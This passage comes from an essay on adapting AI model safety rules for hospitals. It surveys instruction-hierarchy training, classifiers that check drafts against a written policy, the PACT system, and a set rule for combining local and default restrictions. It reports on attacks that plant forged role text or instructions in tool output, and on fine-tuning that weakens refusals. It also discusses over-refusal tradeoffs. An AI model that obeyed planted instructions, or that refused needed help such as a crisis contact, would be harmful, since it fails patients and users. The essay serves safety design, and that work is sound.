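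This makes repair more plausible. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the pattern associated with refusal from the original model's weights into the fine-tuned model's. This requires access to the weights, which most hospitals don't have.

Fine-tuning puts more at risk than a prompt does because it can weaken refusals for every user, even on subjects the institution never considered. If the institution publishes its model, people who download it are exposed too. A bad prompt can be just as harmful while it is in use, but it is easy to reverse. Undoing a fine-tune means returning to the original model, if it is still available, and losing the adaptation. In either case, the institution can't take back a post that people have already read or a record that the assistant has already sent.

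### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's written levels of authority protect people only if the model follows them. In 2024, according to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow compatible instructions and, when instructions conflict, to ignore the lower-priority ones, which researchers call an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI has since published a set of training exercises for it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions while another process kept generating new attacks. The model's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. It also became more helpful on general safety tests, which matters because a model can learn to resist attacks by refusing too much.

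Not every model has learned the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with system prompts and user messages that conflicted over matters such as format and style. Some models favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and for others the placement made no difference. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites tests of 37 model variants in which obeying the system prompt over the user didn't predict resistance to instructions hidden in tool output. It also cites experiments in which models treated text that sounded like a given role as if it came from that role. Attacks that planted forged reasoning in this way succeeded 60% of the time against leading models.

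*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites research finding that describing the ranking of instructions in a prompt helps little, so a hospital can't make up for missing training that way. It can, however, keep some claims of authority out of the conversation. If the senior doctor has to sign in to change what the assistant may disclose, the assistant never has to judge whether a message really comes from her.

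Better ranking of instructions doesn't fix a bad instruction from the hospital itself. It makes things worse when a ward's prompt forbids mentioning the crisis line and a patient asks for it, because the model has learned to put the hospital's text above the patient's.

### Safety settings in the prompt

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Microsoft researchers and academics to make models better at following local safety rules. A deployer writes its rules in ordinary language at the start of the system prompt. A game studio, for example, might allow graphic fights but not severed limbs. The provider reviews the rules, changes them if necessary, and returns a version of the assistant with the approved text in place, which ordinary users can't edit.

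The researchers trained models on 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses under many different rules. They scored the results with a formula that combines usefulness and obedience:

score = (1/n) Σ hᵢ sᵢ

The overall score is the average of hᵢsᵢ over n responses, where hᵢ is how helpful a response is, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is 1 if it follows the deployer's rules and −1 if it breaks them. A good answer to a permitted question might score 0.9, a refusal 0, and a fairly useful answer to a forbidden question −0.6, which gives an average of 0.1.

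The table shows results for rules like those used in training.

| Model and method | Score | Helpful and within the rules | Helpful but breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), rules and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| The same model after training | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, rules in the prompt | 0.264 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o after the first stage of training | 0.361 | 55.7% | 13.3% |

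Training raised both models' scores by making them much more useful, but it also made them break the rules more often. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a game studio. A hospital shouldn't let many good answers offset a dangerous one, so it needs a separate limit on violations. The formula also gives every refusal a 0, whether the assistant declined to write a violent scene or to tell a suicidal patient where to get help.

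Putting examples in the prompt did not work as well as training. Examples helped Llama somewhat, but GPT-4o's score fell from 0.264 to 0.232 when five were added.

### A second model that reads the policy

A deployer can also have a separate classifier check each message or draft against a written policy. OpenAI released an open model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, in 2025. Staff can edit the policy without retraining anything, and the classifier can still block a bad answer if a user persuades the assistant to write one.

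The checker has to be accurate. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues had models check their own drafts and replace any rule-breaking draft with a refusal. For the trained Llama model, this reduced helpful answers that broke the rules from 5.2% to 3.0%, but it also reduced good answers from 52.0% to 45.5%. A model that misjudges a request when answering it may misjudge it again when checking. A filter that can only delete text also can't supply a missing crisis number, so the ward's classifier should flag omissions too, such as when a reply to someone in danger doesn't explain how to reach a nurse.

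Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Alignment*, built the check into the model itself. Their system, PACT, first compares each request with a fixed list of critical risks trained into its weights. It consults the deployer's policy only if nothing on that list applies. The policy specifies, for each further risk, whether to comply, refuse or guide the person toward something safer. In a test with unfamiliar categories of risk, PACT followed permissions to discuss a subject much better than three other models.

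Si and colleagues designed PACT's fixed list to be non-overridable, but 12% of its responses to one collection of manipulative requests were still unsafe. If PACT misclassifies a request at the start, the error affects every later step. Guiding people instead of refusing them raised helpfulness from 0.17 to 0.26 but lowered the share of safe responses from 98.4% to 95.9%. Guidance that includes information on reducing harm is closer to what a patient in crisis needs than a flat refusal, though the researchers didn't test whether responses included a crisis contact.

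### A rule for combining instructions

These methods work better if the hospital and the provider have first settled what local instructions may change. Let D be the set of things the defaults forbid, T the hospital's tightenings, L the loosenings it requests, and A the loosenings that the provider has approved in advance for this kind of deployment. The assistant may then do nothing in the set

F = (D \ L ∩ A) ∪ T

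where the intersection L ∩ A comes first. It contains the loosenings that the hospital has requested and the provider has approved. The rule removes those from D and then adds the tightenings. A request outside A changes nothing, however persuasively the prompt words it. If the same item appears as both a loosening and a tightening, the tightening wins.

As it stands, the rule lets the hospital forbid anything, including mention of a crisis line. It needs one more set, V, of things that the assistant must always be free to do. These include explaining how to get urgent help, giving information that someone needs to stay safe, and saying that it is declining to answer. Nothing in V may also be in D. The rule becomes

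F = (D \ L ∩ A) ∪ (T \ V)

Suppose the hospital makes three requests.

Its pharmacists want detailed information about fatal combinations of medicines so that they can treat overdoses. Providing it loosens a baseline safeguard, but the pharmacy's assistant may do so if A includes this loosening for signed-in clinical staff. The patients' assistant may not, even if a patient types that he is a pharmacist, because A doesn't include the loosening there. That patient can still learn how much of his own morphine is dangerous, because V protects access to that information.

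The chaplain asks that the assistant never talk about suicide, because the subject distresses families. This request tightens the assistant's norms, and the assistant can leave long conversations about suicide to people. But V includes urgent help, so if a patient writes that he wants to die, the assistant must still give him the crisis number and alert a nurse. The prompt should state this exception, or the model may apply the ban too broadly.

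A nurse suggests that the assistant match each patient's tone. The rule allows this instruction because it neither forbids nor permits anything on the lists, but it could still do harm, as a similar line in Grok's prompt did. The unit has to run its safety test with and without the instruction, including messages from patients who are despairing, furious or full of hatred for someone. If more replies fail with the instruction, the unit should drop it or replace it with something narrower, such as "use plain words and don't hurry anyone."

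The rule also doesn't ensure that a model obeys it, but software can apply much of it before any patient writes a message. If a deployer must select its loosenings from a list, the software can reject any outside A without relying on the model's judgment. Free text still needs a human reviewer, and the hospital may have to enforce V itself.

### Whose baseline it is

The people who write these lists have a culture too. OpenAI wrote its red lines in San Francisco, and Si and colleagues, who work for a company in Beijing, wrote PACT's "global" list. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) describes a single model that follows an English-language or a Chinese safety policy depending on a marker in its prompt. The model scored above 95 out of 100 on average under each policy. A hospital in Cairo had no part in writing any of these documents, and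 it might reasonably ask why they set the baseline while its own norms count as local.

Many defaults impose the provider's own customs on communities that cannot change them. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues give the example of alcohol, which adults may legally drink in most Western countries but not in many others. One of their test cases is a publisher for Arab and Islamic readers that wants no alcoholic drinks in its stories. Communities should be able to tighten rules about alcohol, swearing or nudity, or loosen them with approval.

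A much shorter list has broader support. OpenAI's red lines and PACT's list both rule out help with terrorism, violence and weapons of mass destruction. But agreement between two companies does not mean that everyone has consented, and similar wording can hide a disagreement. PACT's list forbids "illicit" surveillance, while OpenAI's forbids mass surveillance, which a government can make legal.

The case for V rests on who would be harmed by a mistake, which is also the question in the contractualist test, so it doesn't depend on such agreement. A patient who doesn't need a crisis number loses a few seconds reading it, while one who needs it and can't find it may die. That is true in Cairo and in San Francisco, including for people whose community leaders would prefer silence. The leaders can reasonably object to the form the help takes. In a country that prosecutes attempted suicide, an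 assistant that automatically calls the police could do more harm than one that gives the number of a confidential service. V should therefore guarantee a way to reach help, and local clinicians and former patients should decide what that help is.
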